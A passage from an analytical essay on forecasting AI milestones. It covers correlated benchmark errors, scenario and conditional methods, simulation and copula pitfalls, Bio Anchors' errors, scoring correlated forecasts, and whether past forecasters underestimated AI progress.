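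A third piece of evidence is a principal component analysis, which looks for the weighted sum of benchmark scores that captures the most variation between models. Epoch AI reports that the first such sum accounted for about half the variance, with positive and fairly similar weights on every benchmark listed. The second was only borderline significant. Models that scored high on it were good at working as agents and poor at vision and mathematics, and the top five were all Anthropic's, which is why it is called "Claudiness". The analysis filled in missing scores from similar models, which may overstate how much of the variance the first sum captures.

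The analysis also offers two possible explanations for why one factor dominates. Models may have one underlying ability, so that a developer who improves it improves everything. Or they may have many separate abilities, which developers improve together because customers want them all and there is money to pay for the work. Benchmark scores look much the same in both cases. Claudiness gives some support to the second explanation, since Anthropic concentrated on coding and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics.

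Correlations estimated from past scores are safer to use in forecasts if the first explanation is true. Under the second, the common factor is largely investment. A funding crisis would slow progress on every benchmark at once, but a company that moved its money from mathematics to coding would make progress in the two fields diverge.

### Revenue, adoption and public concern

Ho and colleagues warn that their benchmarks probably lean towards mathematics and reasoning and cover little of the work that people are paid for. A factor estimated from these benchmarks may not determine how much customers buy or what voters worry about. The AI Digest respondents got the benchmarks about right but missed on revenue and public concern, in opposite directions. If one factor had driven all of these outcomes, their forecasts of revenue and public concern should have been about right too.

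Forecast errors also differed between benchmarks in 2025. Staff of AI Futures Project did well against other forecasters on Cybench, where progress beat the group's forecast. Two of them, Daniel Kokotajlo and Thomas Larsen, did worst on RE-Bench, where they had expected too much progress. These results come from a single year, so they provide only one observation of how the outcomes occur together, no matter how many people took part.

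A forecaster can allow for this by making some milestones depend less on the common factor. Suppose a revenue milestone has a 44% chance in a fast year and a 24% chance in a slow one, again 30% overall. If one of the ten benchmark milestones arrives, the chance of a fast year rises from 30% to 72%. The chance of another benchmark milestone then rises to 55%, but the chance of the revenue milestone rises only to 38%. The forecast for a milestone about public concern might hardly change.

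### Named scenarios

Ten yes-or-no milestones have 1,024 possible combinations of outcomes, far too many to judge one by one. The forecaster can reduce the work by describing a few scenarios, exactly one of which must happen, and giving each scenario a probability and each milestone a probability within each scenario. To find the probability of any combination, the forecaster multiplies its probability within each scenario by that scenario's probability and adds the results.

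The scenario probabilities must also match the forecaster's separate forecast for each milestone. If they imply a 40% chance of a milestone that the forecaster had put at 30%, one of the numbers needs to change.

Treating milestones as independent within a scenario is reasonable only if the scenario includes their main shared causes. Scenarios defined only by the speed of progress can omit some of these causes. For example, models might improve quickly in a year when companies hold back releases for safety reasons, and benchmark milestones that depend on public models would then all be missed. Adding that case as a third scenario solves the problem, but the forecaster then has to estimate one more probability per milestone.

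### Conditional questions

Another method is to ask how one outcome would change the forecast of another. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, a working paper from the Forecasting Research Institute, used this method to study whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. They interviewed 24 people, mostly AI experts, about earlier events that would change their minds, and turned the answers into 75 forecasting questions. Eight forecasters with strong track records then gave three probabilities: P(U) for the final outcome U, P(c) for the earlier event c, and P(U | c) for U if c happens.

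The fourth number follows from these:

P(U | not c) = [P(U) − P(c) × P(U | c)] / [1 − P(c)].

For two of the ten milestones, P(U) and P(c) are both 30% and P(U | c) is 55%. The formula gives a 19% chance of reaching U if c is not reached. A negative result means that the answers contradict each other. For example, someone who says 30% for U, 60% for c and 70% for U given c has implied at least 42% for U, because 70% of 60% is 42%. The survey software checked for such contradictions and asked people to revise their answers.

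The number of scenarios grows quickly as conditions are added. McCaslin and colleagues also asked about every combination of answers to four of the questions, which makes sixteen scenarios, and considered the task so laborious that they gave it only to the eight forecasters. Conditional questions are therefore most useful for a few events that would shift many forecasts.

The researchers rate these questions by the share of the uncertainty about U that learning the answer to c would remove, on average. In the ten-milestone example, learning the outcome of one milestone removes about 10% of the uncertainty about another. Their best question, which asked whether AI would cause large-scale deaths and the response would be ineffective, averaged 6.3%. None of the popular questions they took from forecasting platforms reached 0.3%.

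People disagreed widely about the conditional probabilities. One question was whether, by 2030, AI systems would be preventing many people from accessing their money, voting or moving freely. On average, the eight forecasters thought a "yes" would multiply the risk of extinction by 13, while a separate group of worried experts thought it would multiply it by 1.9. They differed partly because the forecasters started from a risk of 0.25% and the experts from 17%, which left the experts' estimate less room to rise. The first of these questions resolve in 2030, so nobody yet knows whether such conditional forecasts are accurate.

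### Simulation with shared parameters

A simulation can produce a joint forecast. Each run draws one value for every uncertain parameter and computes the dates of all the milestones from those values. Two milestones that depend on the same parameter then tend to be early or late in the same runs, even if the parameters are independent of each other.

METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) is small enough to show how this works. It has eight parameters, and its main output is f, the share of AI research tasks that AI can do. The log-odds of f rise with effective compute, which is the amount of computation multiplied by the efficiency of the software:

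ln(f / (1 − f)) = v × ln(effective compute / E),

where E is the effective compute at which f is one half, and v sets how quickly better AI turns into more automation. METR takes 1/v to be between 1.5 and 4.2. At the growth rates it assumes for early 2026, effective compute rises 13-fold a year. Holding that pace constant gives the times in the table. In the full model, automation speeds up research, so the later stages come sooner.

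| Time after 50% automation | 1/v = 1.5 | 1/v = 4.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Until 90% automation | 1.3 years | 3.6 years |
| Until 99% automation | 2.7 years | 7.5 years |

Suppose the two values of 1/v are equally likely. The chance of 90% automation within three years is then 50%, and so is the chance of 99% within five. The chance of both is also 50%, because they happen in the same runs. Multiplying the two separate forecasts would give 25%. Forecasters can get the joint probability from the share of runs in which both happen, so model builders should publish the runs as well as the median dates.

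METR based its model on AI Futures Project's much more detailed simulation, the AI Futures Model, which has 33 parameters. One of these sets whether each doubling of the time horizon is harder or easier than the last. According to METR, changing that parameter alone can move the arrival of an automated coder, an AI that can do all of a company's programming, from 2028 to 2049. Later milestones in the simulation build on automated coding, so they move too. METR left time horizons out of its own model partly because of this sensitivity.

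Simulated correlations are reliable only if the model's structure is sound. METR's parameters are educated guesses, and METR says it probably cannot backtest the model on earlier years because AI did so little AI research before 2025. Forecasters can check part of the structure more directly with Epoch AI's published curves, which convert an ECI value into an expected score on each benchmark. Drawing one future ECI value per run and reading all the scores from the curves gives a joint forecast based on real results. Each score still needs its own noise, or the simulated scores will be too strongly correlated.

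### Why a Gaussian copula can miss joint extremes

A copula is a formula that combines separate forecasts into a joint one without changing any of them. The most common, the Gaussian copula, gives each milestone a hidden score from a normal distribution, with a chosen correlation between the scores. A milestone with a 30% chance arrives if its score is in the top 30% of that distribution.

With a hidden correlation of 0.56, the copula reproduces the 55% chance of a second milestone after a first. It then gives a 28% chance that none of the ten arrives and a 16% chance that seven or more do, compared with 19.5% and 21% in the fast-or-slow model. So for milestones with ordinary probabilities, the copula's first figure is somewhat too high and its second somewhat too low, but both are far better than those from assuming independence.

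The problem arises with rare events. If two milestones each have a 1% chance of arriving and the correlation is still 0.56, the first arrives only if its hidden score is at least 2.3 standard deviations above average. When the first score is 2.3, the expected score on the second is about 0.56 × 2.3 = 1.3, one standard deviation short of the threshold. The rest of the first score came from chance factors that don't affect the second milestone. The shortfall grows as the events become rarer.

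| Chance of each milestone | Chance of the second if the first arrives |
|---|---|
| 30% | 55% |
| 1% | 16% |
| 0.1% | 7% |

The copula may understate how often extreme outcomes occur together. If each milestone has a 1% chance, and half of that chance comes from a single research breakthrough that would bring both, the chance of both is at least 0.5%, about three times the copula's 0.16%. A correlation estimated from ordinary years contains no information about such a breakthrough. Forecasters can model the breakthrough as a separate scenario and use the copula for the remaining cases.

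### One wrong input in Bio Anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra published a forecast known as Bio Anchors, which put the median date of human-level AI in the 2050s. She estimated how much computation training such a system would take, using comparisons with the human brain, and how fast developers' effective compute would grow. She then calculated the date by dividing the first estimate by the second on a logarithmic scale.

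According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, an Astral Codex Ten blog post that draws on a 2025 review by John Crox, Cotra's biggest error was underestimating algorithmic progress, the rate at which better methods reduce the computation needed for a given result. She assumed an improvement of about 30% a year, while Epoch AI's data suggested about 200%, a tripling. She also left out the lengthening of training runs, but she came close on how fast spending would grow and how fast computation would get cheaper.

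Changing that rate changes every date calculated from it. Effective compute grows 10.7-fold a year on Epoch AI's figures, which include a threefold gain from algorithms. With Cotra's 1.3-fold gain instead, it grows about 4.7-fold a year. The table shows how long it takes to reach three levels of effective compute at each pace.

| Increase needed | Algorithms improve 3-fold a year | Algorithms improve 1.3-fold a year | Delay |
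|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000-fold | 2.9 years | 4.5 years | 1.6 years |
| 1,000,000-fold | 5.8 years | 9.0 years | 3.1 years |
| 1,000,000,000-fold | 8.7 years | 13.4 years | 4.7 years |

A forecaster with twenty milestones on this scale would have been late on all twenty, and latest on the most distant. An error in the starting point instead moves every date by the same amount. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422* passes on a reader's criticism of Cotra's assumption that the algorithms of 2020 were about 300 times less efficient than the brain. She based it on comparisons, such as dialysis machines with kidneys, that would have given much the same answer twenty years earlier or later. If that figure was off by a factor of ten, each date moves by about a year and a half at the slower pace.

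Cotra based her estimate of algorithmic progress mainly on one paper about image classifiers, by Hernandez and Brown. They found that the computation needed for a fixed result halved every 16 months, a gain of 68% a year. She then chose a slower rate because she thought narrow tasks with clear benchmarks would improve faster than general ability. On a logarithmic scale, that adjustment accounts for about 30% of her error, and the paper's estimate accounts for the rest. Astral Codex Ten suggests that the paper's task was already easy and that researchers had already made most of the available gains on it.

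Tom Davidson's 2023 update of the forecast moved the median from 2053 to 2043 but also underestimated algorithmic progress, so it gave little independent support to Cotra's rate. Today's forecasts could repeat the problem. METR assumes in its model that software efficiency improves fivefold a year. Ho and colleagues estimate sixfold for a closely related quantity, with results from 1 to 50 depending on which family of models they use. Forecasters who all adopt a figure near five could all make the same mistake, so they should let this parameter vary widely in a simulation.

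### Is a rough correlation better than none?

A fair objection is that nobody has enough data to estimate these correlations. Epoch AI required each pair of benchmarks to have at least five models in common, but a correlation of 0.73 estimated from only five models has a 95% interval of roughly −0.4 to 0.98. Having many pairs helps less than it seems to, because the same models appear in most of them. Data on forecast errors are even scarcer, because each year provides only one new value of the common factor, no matter how many questions people ask.

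But a joint forecast that leaves out correlation assumes it is zero, which is also an estimate. The table shows the penalty for different assumptions across the ten milestones. It compares five forecasters who all give each milestone a 30% chance and a fast year a 30% chance, but assume different gaps between fast and slow years. The penalty is a forecaster's expected log score for the full joint forecast minus the expected score of someone who uses the true model.

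| Chance of each milestone in a fast / slow year | Correlation between two milestones | Chance of seven or more | Penalty if the truth is 72% / 12% | Penalty if the milestones are independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% / 30% | 0 | 1% | 1.19 | 0 |
| 51% / 21% | 0.09 | 6% | 0.44 | 0.10 |
| 72% / 12% | 0.36 | 21% | 0 | 0.86 |
| 82.5% / 7.5% | 0.56 | 28% | 0.18 | 1.84 |
| 93% / 3% | 0.81 | 30% | 1.15 | 4.13 |

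Someone who assumes a quarter of the true correlation avoids more than half the penalty for assuming none, and loses only 0.10 if the milestones are independent. When the true correlation is 0.36, a guess that is somewhat too high is also much better than a guess of zero. But the objection holds for large guesses. A guess of 0.81 does about as badly as zero in that case, and far worse if the milestones are independent. This is a reason not to use the 0.73 correlation between benchmark rankings unadjusted in a forecast.

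Most of the evidence points to a positive correlation between forecast errors on different benchmark milestones, so assuming a modest positive correlation is safer than assuming zero. The case for doing so is much weaker for pairs such as a benchmark score and public concern, where even the sign of the correlation is uncertain.

Forecasters who can't settle on one value can average the joint probabilities from several. An equal mix of independence and the 72% / 12% model gives an 11% chance of seven or more arrivals. Its log score is never more than ln 2 (about 0.69) worse than that of the better model.

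## Scoring a set of forecasts that share errors

The average Brier score remains a proper score when milestones are correlated. The expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values, whether or not the terms are independent, so for n scores S₁ to Sₙ

E[(S₁ + … + Sₙ)/n] = (E[S₁] + … + E[Sₙ])/n,

and honest probabilities minimize every term on the right. Someone who expects ten milestones to arrive mostly together still does best by reporting the probability they believe for each one. What correlation changes is how far luck can move the average from its expected value.

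### The effective number of questions

If every score has variance σ² and every pair of scores has correlation ρ, the variance of the average is

(σ²/n) × (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

With independent scores it would be σ²/n. A set of n correlated questions therefore carries as much evidence as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones, which is the effective number of questions.

The ten milestones each have a 72% chance in a fast year and a 12% chance in a slow one. If a forecaster gives each of them 30%, the correlation between any two scores is 0.36, so the effective number of independent forecasts is 10/4.24, or about 2.4. The forecaster's expected average Brier score is 0.21. The standard error of that average is 0.12, but a scorer who assumed independence would calculate 0.06.

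Adding more questions about the same year hardly helps, because the effective number of independent questions can never exceed 1/ρ, which is 2.8 here. Spreading the questions over several years helps a great deal if the errors in different years are independent.

| Thirty questions, ρ = 0.36 within a year | Effective number |
|---|---|
| All about one year | 2.6 |
| Fifteen about each of two years | 5.0 |
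| Three about each of ten years | 17.4 |

Asking more questions about a single year therefore cannot provide the roughly 84 independent questions needed to distinguish a true rate of 30% from one of 40%.

The formula uses the correlation between scores, which can differ from the correlation between outcomes. The Brier score (p − y)² equals p² + (1 − 2p)y, because y is either 0 or 1. The score therefore rises with y if p is below 50% and falls with y if p is above 50%. If two milestones are both forecast at 30%, their scores have the same correlation as their outcomes. If one is forecast at 30% and the other at 70%, the correlation between their scores has the opposite sign, because a fast year makes the first score worse and the second better.

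Nobody can estimate ρ well from one or two years of results, so it makes sense to try several values. For ten questions, the effective number of independent questions is 5.3 if ρ is 0.1 and 1.6 if ρ is 0.6.

### Comparing two forecasters

To compare two forecasters, a scorer can take the difference between their scores on each question and average the differences. This paired comparison removes most of the effect of hard and easy questions, since both people faced the same ones. It does not always remove the shared surprise. If A reports a and B reports b, the difference in their Brier scores is

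(a − y)² − (b − y)² = (a − b)(a + b − 2y).

Suppose forecaster A gives 40% and forecaster B gives 20% to each of the ten milestones. A scores better than B on every milestone that arrives, so in a fast year A wins on nearly all of them. The standard error of the average score difference is 0.12, twice what it would be if the milestones were independent. Now suppose A gives 40% to five of the milestones and 20% to the other five, and B does the reverse. A fast year then helps both forecasters equally, and the standard error falls to 0.05. Ten milestones can therefore provide some evidence about who is better at picking which ones come first, but very little about whose view of the overall pace is right.

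A scorer can avoid choosing a value for ρ by resampling whole periods. Suppose A and B both answered six questions in each of four years, and A's average penalty exceeded B's by 0.10, −0.02, 0.08 and −0.04 in those years. B leads by 0.03 on average. The scorer draws four years at random, allowing repeats, keeps all six questions from every year drawn, and computes the average difference. The scorer repeats this thousands of times and uses the standard deviation of the averages as the standard error of B's lead.

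Resampling whole years gives a standard error of 0.030 here, so B's lead is one standard error. If the 24 individual differences have a standard deviation of 0.08, resampling them one by one would give a standard error of 0.016, and the same lead would look nearly significant. Resampling whole years has the advantage of treating the four years as four observations, but four are too few for the method to work well, since only 35 different selections are possible and the resulting standard error is about 13% too small.

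Clustering by calendar year can separate forecasts that share errors. Two questions that resolve on the same model belong in one cluster even if their deadlines fall in different years, and two-year forecasts made every January cover overlapping periods. The scorer should choose the clusters before looking at the results.

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a paired comparison between ten professional forecasters and a team of ten forecasting bots on Metaculus. The professionals led by 0.26 points a question with a p-value of 0.935, which implies a standard error of about 3 points, so this season alone is almost no evidence that either team is better. But the professionals also led in all five earlier seasons listed, and two equally good teams would produce six wins for the same side only 3% of the time. The gap had become small by the last two seasons, so the six wins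 are mostly evidence about the earlier bots.

### Scoring combinations of outcomes

An average of single scores also cannot reward a forecaster for knowing that milestones will arrive together. For example, there might be a 40% chance of a fast world, where three milestones have chances of 80%, 70% and 75%, and a 60% chance of a slow world, where they have chances of 25%, 20% and 20%. The milestones' overall probabilities are then 47%, 40% and 42%.

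For all three to happen, the joint forecast gives

0.4 × (0.80 × 0.70 × 0.75) + 0.6 × (0.25 × 0.20 × 0.20) = 17.4%,

while multiplying the single probabilities gives 7.9%. The joint log score is −ln of the probability given to the combination that actually occurred.

| What happens | Joint forecast | Product of single forecasts | Log score, joint | Log score, product | Average Brier score, either forecast |
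|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None of the three | 29.4% | 18.4% | 1.22 | 1.69 | 0.19 |
| Only the first | 12.0% | 16.4% | 2.12 | 1.81 | 0.21 |
| All three | 17.4% | 7.9% | 1.75 | 2.54 | 0.33 |

The last column has one figure per row because both forecasts contain the same three single probabilities. Adding the three separate log scores doesn't distinguish the forecasts either, since for both the sum equals the log score of the product. Only the joint log score distinguishes them. On that score, the joint forecast does better when the milestones all arrive or all fail, and the product does better when some arrive and others don't.

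Scoring sets of three milestones distinguishes the joint forecasts slowly. If the two-world model is right, its expected advantage is 0.10 per set, with a standard deviation of 0.47, so a lead of two standard errors takes more than 80 independent sets. Larger sets are far more informative: with the ten milestones above, the expected advantage is 1.19 and about ten periods are enough. Anyone who wants to test a joint forecast within a working lifetime should therefore ask about many milestones in each period, as well as many periods.

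### Scoring several quantities at once

For numerical outcomes, such as next year's scores on several benchmarks, the energy score extends the CRPS to more than one quantity:

energy score = E|X − y| − ½ E|X − X′|,

where y is the list of actual outcomes, X and X′ are two independent draws from the forecast, and the bars mean the straight-line distance between two lists. The first term penalizes a forecast that is far from the outcome. The second term compensates a forecaster for honest spread. With a single quantity the formula gives the CRPS.

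The variogram score looks at the gaps between quantities. For each pair of quantities i and j it compares the actual gap with the expected one:

variogram score = sum over pairs of ( |yᵢ − yⱼ|ᵖ − E|Xᵢ − Xⱼ|ᵖ )²,

where the power p is often 0.5 or 1. The example below uses 1 and counts each pair once.

Suppose two forecasters both think each of two benchmark scores will be either 40% or 80%, with equal probability. The first expects the two scores to be equal, and the second thinks they are independent. Both forecasters get a CRPS of 10 points on each benchmark, whichever of these scores occur.

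| Outcome | Energy score, expects equal scores | Energy score, expects independence | Variogram score, expects equal scores | Variogram score, expects independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both benchmarks at 80% | 14.1 | 17.1 | 0 | 400 |
| One at 80%, the other at 40% | 25.9 | 17.1 | 1,600 | 400 |

The variogram score is much more sensitive to the assumed dependence, but it is unaffected by errors that shift every quantity by the same amount. If both benchmark results were 10%, the first forecaster would still score 0. The score is proper but not strictly proper, so a scorer should use it alongside the CRPS or the energy score. Both joint scores depend on units, so quantities such as revenue and time horizons need a common scale first, for instance logarithms divided by their usual yearly spread. A forecaster who has run a simulation can compute either score by replacing each expected value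 with an average over the runs.

Few forecasters of AI milestones have stated joint probabilities, so most of the track record consists of forecasts of individual milestones. The methods above can still show how much evidence that record contains.

### Forecasts that were about right on average

The longest test started in 2016, when AI Impacts, a research group, asked machine-learning researchers about 32 narrow tasks, such as writing a top-forty hit. The researchers estimated how many years it would take for each task to have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. In *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"*, Levermore (2023) compared the median answers with what AI had publicly achieved by February 2023. He estimated that the researchers had expected about nine of the tasks to be achieved by then, and judged that ten had been. The forecasts' Brier score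 was 0.19.

Levermore then stretched or shrank all the waiting times by a factor of 1.5, which raised the score to 0.26 or 0.27. Randomly shuffling the forecasts between tasks raised it to 0.31, though he tried only one shuffle. He judged that text generation and coding had progressed faster than expected, and game playing and robotics more slowly.

A score of 0.19 is only modestly better than the 0.22 that would have come from giving every task a 28% chance (nine out of 32). The closeness of the expected count, nine, to the actual count, ten, is also weak evidence of accuracy. If the tasks were independent, luck would typically move the count by about two in either direction, and with a correlation of only 0.1 between tasks, by about four. The researchers could therefore have misjudged the overall pace substantially and still have come this close. Levermore was also unsure which tasks had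 happened, and his 90% interval for the count ran from 7 to 15. He rounded probabilities down to the nearest one given, which made the forecasts look more cautious than they were.

Prieto pooled the 69 resolved questions from the Metaculus tournament and found no evidence of bias in either direction, because forecasts that were too low on benchmarks cancelled out those that were too high on computing power and publications. The forecasts were also not very informative. Their average score was 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all numerical questions on Metaculus. Higher scores are better, and a score of 0 is no better than spreading probability evenly over the question's range.

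Prieto's test of bias treats the 69 questions as independent. They probably weren't, but he saw no common cause behind the ten biggest misses, which suggests the effective number of independent questions was higher than it would be for a set of questions only about benchmarks. He also doubts whether some of the questions measured AI progress. Publication counts over six months may follow conference deadlines, and the supercomputer ranking used for some computing questions mostly covers machines that run physical simulations.

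### MATH and MMLU: a few model releases, many forecasts

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt's research group commissioned Hypermind, a platform that pays forecasters for accuracy, to provide forecasts for four benchmarks. Two were MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, and MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams. The other two tested video recognition and whether image classifiers resist deliberately misleading changes to a picture. In *AI forecasting one year in*, Steinhardt (2022) scored the forecasts for June 2022.

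| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | about 68% |
| Something Something v2 (video) | 73.0% | somewhat higher than forecast |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 (robustness) | 70.4% | somewhat lower than forecast |

The outcomes for MATH and MMLU were far in the tails of the forecast distributions. Hypermind's software limited how wide a distribution could be, which may explain part of the MMLU miss but does not explain the MATH miss. Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a group of experienced forecasters, for a separate MATH forecast without such limits, and the 2022 result was already near the 75th percentile of their distribution for 2026.

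The best-known example of forecasters underestimating AI progress, on the MATH benchmark, depended on a single release. Google's Minerva set the record on the day the question resolved. The previous record was about 7%, so if the deadline had been one day earlier, the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high.

Steinhardt (2023), in *AI forecasting two years in*, reports different results a year later. The MATH record in June 2023 was 69.6%, at the 41st percentile of the distribution he had published the previous July, and the MMLU record was at his 66th percentile. The Metaculus crowd did about as well or slightly better. Hypermind's forecasters were again far too low on MMLU, but the MATH result fell within their range. Steinhardt warns that this is a sample of two. The effective sample may be closer to one, because both records came from GPT-4, with extra mathematical training for MATH.

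The same two benchmarks appeared in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants included superforecasters, who have strong records on other topics, and experts in fields such as AI. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had resolved. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* lists the probabilities the two groups gave to the AI results that occurred.

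| AI result | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU score | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY score (questions on long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The four outcomes show that the superforecasters gave too little weight to fast progress, but the size of their mistake is much less certain than the product of their forecasts suggests. Multiplying each column gives a chance of one in 500 for the experts and one in 32,000 for the superforecasters that all four events would happen, but this treats the events as independent. Nobody asked for joint probabilities, and the superforecasters' separate forecasts allow a joint chance of up to 2.3%, if they thought the Olympiad result would come only if the other three did. With a correlation of 0.36, the four questions provide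 about as much information as two independent ones.

Some of the error also came from late information. In the first stage of the tournament, the superforecasters' 95th percentile for MATH in 2024 was 55%, just above what Minerva had scored around the time they answered. Steinhardt thinks the experts may have done better partly because they had heard of Minerva in time.

Across all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat a simple extrapolation of the current trend, or even a rule that nothing would change. Those rules did well because many questions were about rare events that did not occur or quantities that change slowly. An overall average can therefore hide a large difference on one cluster of related questions, so a scorer should report the clusters separately.

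### Forecasts from 2025 and 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute now regularly collects forecasts from experts, superforecasters and members of the public through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). The early results show the same pattern. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, the median expert expected the best score to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed.

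*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) collects this and similar cases from the 18 months to October 2026. Todd, who writes about AI and is a member of the panel, also scores his own forecasts. He forecast that the record on FrontierMath would be 32% at the end of 2026, but it had reached 40% by the end of 2025. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have $90 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026, and the two companies passed $100 billion in July. In a December 2024 survey, the median forecast from more than 1,000 AI researchers was that AI would not solve a famous open problem in mathematics until about 2054. OpenAI claimed such a solution in September 2026, though mathematicians have yet to confirm it.

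Errors about the pace of progress do not explain all of these misses. Todd gives a FrontierMath score of 94% for September 2026, after Epoch AI corrected the benchmark, so part of the jump from 40% is probably due to the corrections. The panel's forecasts of METR's 80% time horizon were also too low, but early respondents could not have seen the result for Claude Mythos Preview, so they started from the wrong baseline and may also have assumed the wrong trend.

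Todd's own record also provides few observations. Of his five formal forecasts, three were on course to end inside his intervals and two were much too low. He attributes his errors largely to one judgement. In early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would continue, and he often placed his forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one. If he is right, his low forecasts for FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro came from the same mistake.

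### Are forecasters systematically too slow?

The case that forecasters systematically underestimate AI progress is substantial. Forecasts of benchmark scores were too low in the Metaculus tournament, Steinhardt's first round, the XPT and LEAP, and some were far too low. These efforts involved different people and asked for forecasts in different ways. People with impressive records in geopolitics did worse than AI experts, as one would expect if the problem were a general reluctance to believe in rapid change. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review of the field, accordingly describes the underestimation as systematic.

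*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) bases its claim about forecasts from 2021 to 2023 on Steinhardt's experiment, and quotes his remark that results fell in the far right tail. He made that remark about the first year only. In the second year, he and the Metaculus crowd were about right, so the claim is weaker than it sounds.

The number of separate periods is also small. The table leaves aside revenue and public opinion, and covers only benchmarks and technical tasks.

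| Period | Forecasts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 to early 2023 | AI Impacts survey | About right |
| Up to mid-2023 | Metaculus tournament, benchmark questions | Too slow |
| Mid-2021 to mid-2022 | Steinhardt's first round | Too slow on three benchmarks, too fast on one |
| Mid-2022 to mid-2023 | Steinhardt's second round | About right, apart from Hypermind on MMLU |
| 2022 to mid-2025 | XPT | Too slow |
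| 2025 | AI Digest survey | Mostly about right |
| Mid-2025 to autumn 2026 | LEAP | Too slow |

Four rows lean towards "too slow" and none leans the other way. If the four were independent, and errors in either direction equally likely, they would all agree one time in eight. They are not independent, because the first three overlap in time and Minerva's result on MATH affected at least two of them. The pattern is therefore suggestive, but it could easily be chance.

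The choice of which questions to score, and when, can make forecasts look too slow or too fast. People write forecasting questions about new benchmarks on which models score badly, and developers then work on those benchmarks. Reviews done before the deadlines, such as Todd's, also tend to make past forecasts look too slow, and his median of $225 billion for revenue at the end of 2026 may still turn out too high. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) similarly describes how Cotra, amid news of AI proving theorems, concluded that progress had already passed her forecast about AI papers in top mathematics journals, then checked and found the matter more ambiguous.

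Famous predictions give the opposite result to survey answers. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), an unsigned website that grades "the loudest public predictions", had settled five by September 2026. Four were wrong because they expected progress too soon, including a prediction that radiologists would be obsolete and one that AI would write 90% of code by 2025. The only correct one was that AI would win a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which the superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance. Neither five predictions picked for their prominence nor the most memorable benchmark surprises are evidence about forecasters in general.

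Forecasters have also expected change too quickly on questions other than benchmarks. Respondents to the AI Digest survey overestimated public concern about AI, and the AI 2027 scenario predicted somewhat faster progress than occurred. The XPT participants were too slow on AI, but they were not cautious about technology in general. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 or $4.50 per kilogram by 2024, but it cost $7.50. They also expected machines to capture at least thirty times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines actually captured.

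The claim is best supported for scores on difficult benchmarks. Since 2021, typical forecasts of these scores have been too low more often than too high, and they have given far too little probability to large jumps. This doesn't justify making every AI forecast earlier.

How far to move benchmark forecasts depends on how many observations the record contains. Suppose past forecasts were six months late on average, errors had a standard deviation of twelve months, and a forecaster started out thinking that any general bias was zero, give or take six months (all invented figures). If the record amounts to three independent observations, the bias estimate has a variance of 144/3 = 48, and the best correction is

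6 × 36/(36 + 48) = 2.6 months.

If the forecaster counted 38 resolved questions as 38 independent observations, the same calculation would give 5.4 months, about twice as much.

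## Sudden changes in the pace of progress

A correction for past lateness works only if future errors resemble past ones. Suppose forecast dates for benchmark milestones were too late because progress sped up in 2024. Forecasters who have since adopted the faster trend no longer need the correction, but they will need a larger one if progress speeds up again.

A structural break is a lasting change in the process that generates the data, such as a new growth rate.

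### What one surprising result can mean

Suppose the record score on an index has risen by 10 points a quarter and now stands at 40. A forecaster expects 50 next quarter, but the result is 60. At least four causes could have produced that result.

| Cause | Next four results | Old model that scored 40, tested again |
|---|---|---|
| Outlier | 60, 60, 70, 80 | 40 |
| One-time jump | 60, 70, 80, 90 | 40 |
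| Structural break (growth doubles) | 60, 80, 100, 120 | 40 |
| Changed instrument | 60, 70, 80, 90 | 50 |

An outlier is a single unusual result, perhaps from a lucky test run, after which the old trend resumes. A one-time jump permanently raises the level, but the growth rate stays the same. This might happen when a company trains one much larger model. A changed instrument is a change in the test that raises scores even though models are improving no faster than before.

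Evaluators can immediately identify a changed instrument by retesting an old model. Only later results can distinguish the other three causes, and confusing them leads to large forecast errors. For example, a forecaster who mistakes a jump for a break expects 120 in the fourth quarter, when the record will be 90.

Claude Mythos Preview posed this problem in April 2026. On the AECI, Anthropic's in-house version of the ECI, the company's leading models up to Claude Opus 4.6 had improved by about 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above that line, which put it five months ahead of the trend. The later Claude Opus 4.7 was only 1 point above the line. Its score is weak evidence that Mythos was an outlier, because Opus 4.7 belongs to a smaller family of models and the next Mythos model might not fall back toward the line.

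### Why forecasters recognise breaks late

Suppose an index has been rising by 8 points a year, and its growth doubles. Evaluators publish one leading result a quarter, with a random error of 2 points. (In Epoch AI's table of ECI scores, the 95% intervals for five leading models of 2024 and early 2025 are 5 to 13 points wide, so their standard deviations run from about 1 to 3 points.)

After n quarters, the old trend is 2n points too low. If forecasters know the old trend and the date of the break exactly, their estimate of the extra growth will on average be this many standard errors above zero:

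(d/σ) × √(n(n + 1)(2n + 1)/6),

where d is the extra growth per quarter and σ is the error of one result. Forecasters who want to rule out a one-time jump can't count the higher level as evidence. They have only the slope of the results since the break, and the figure falls to

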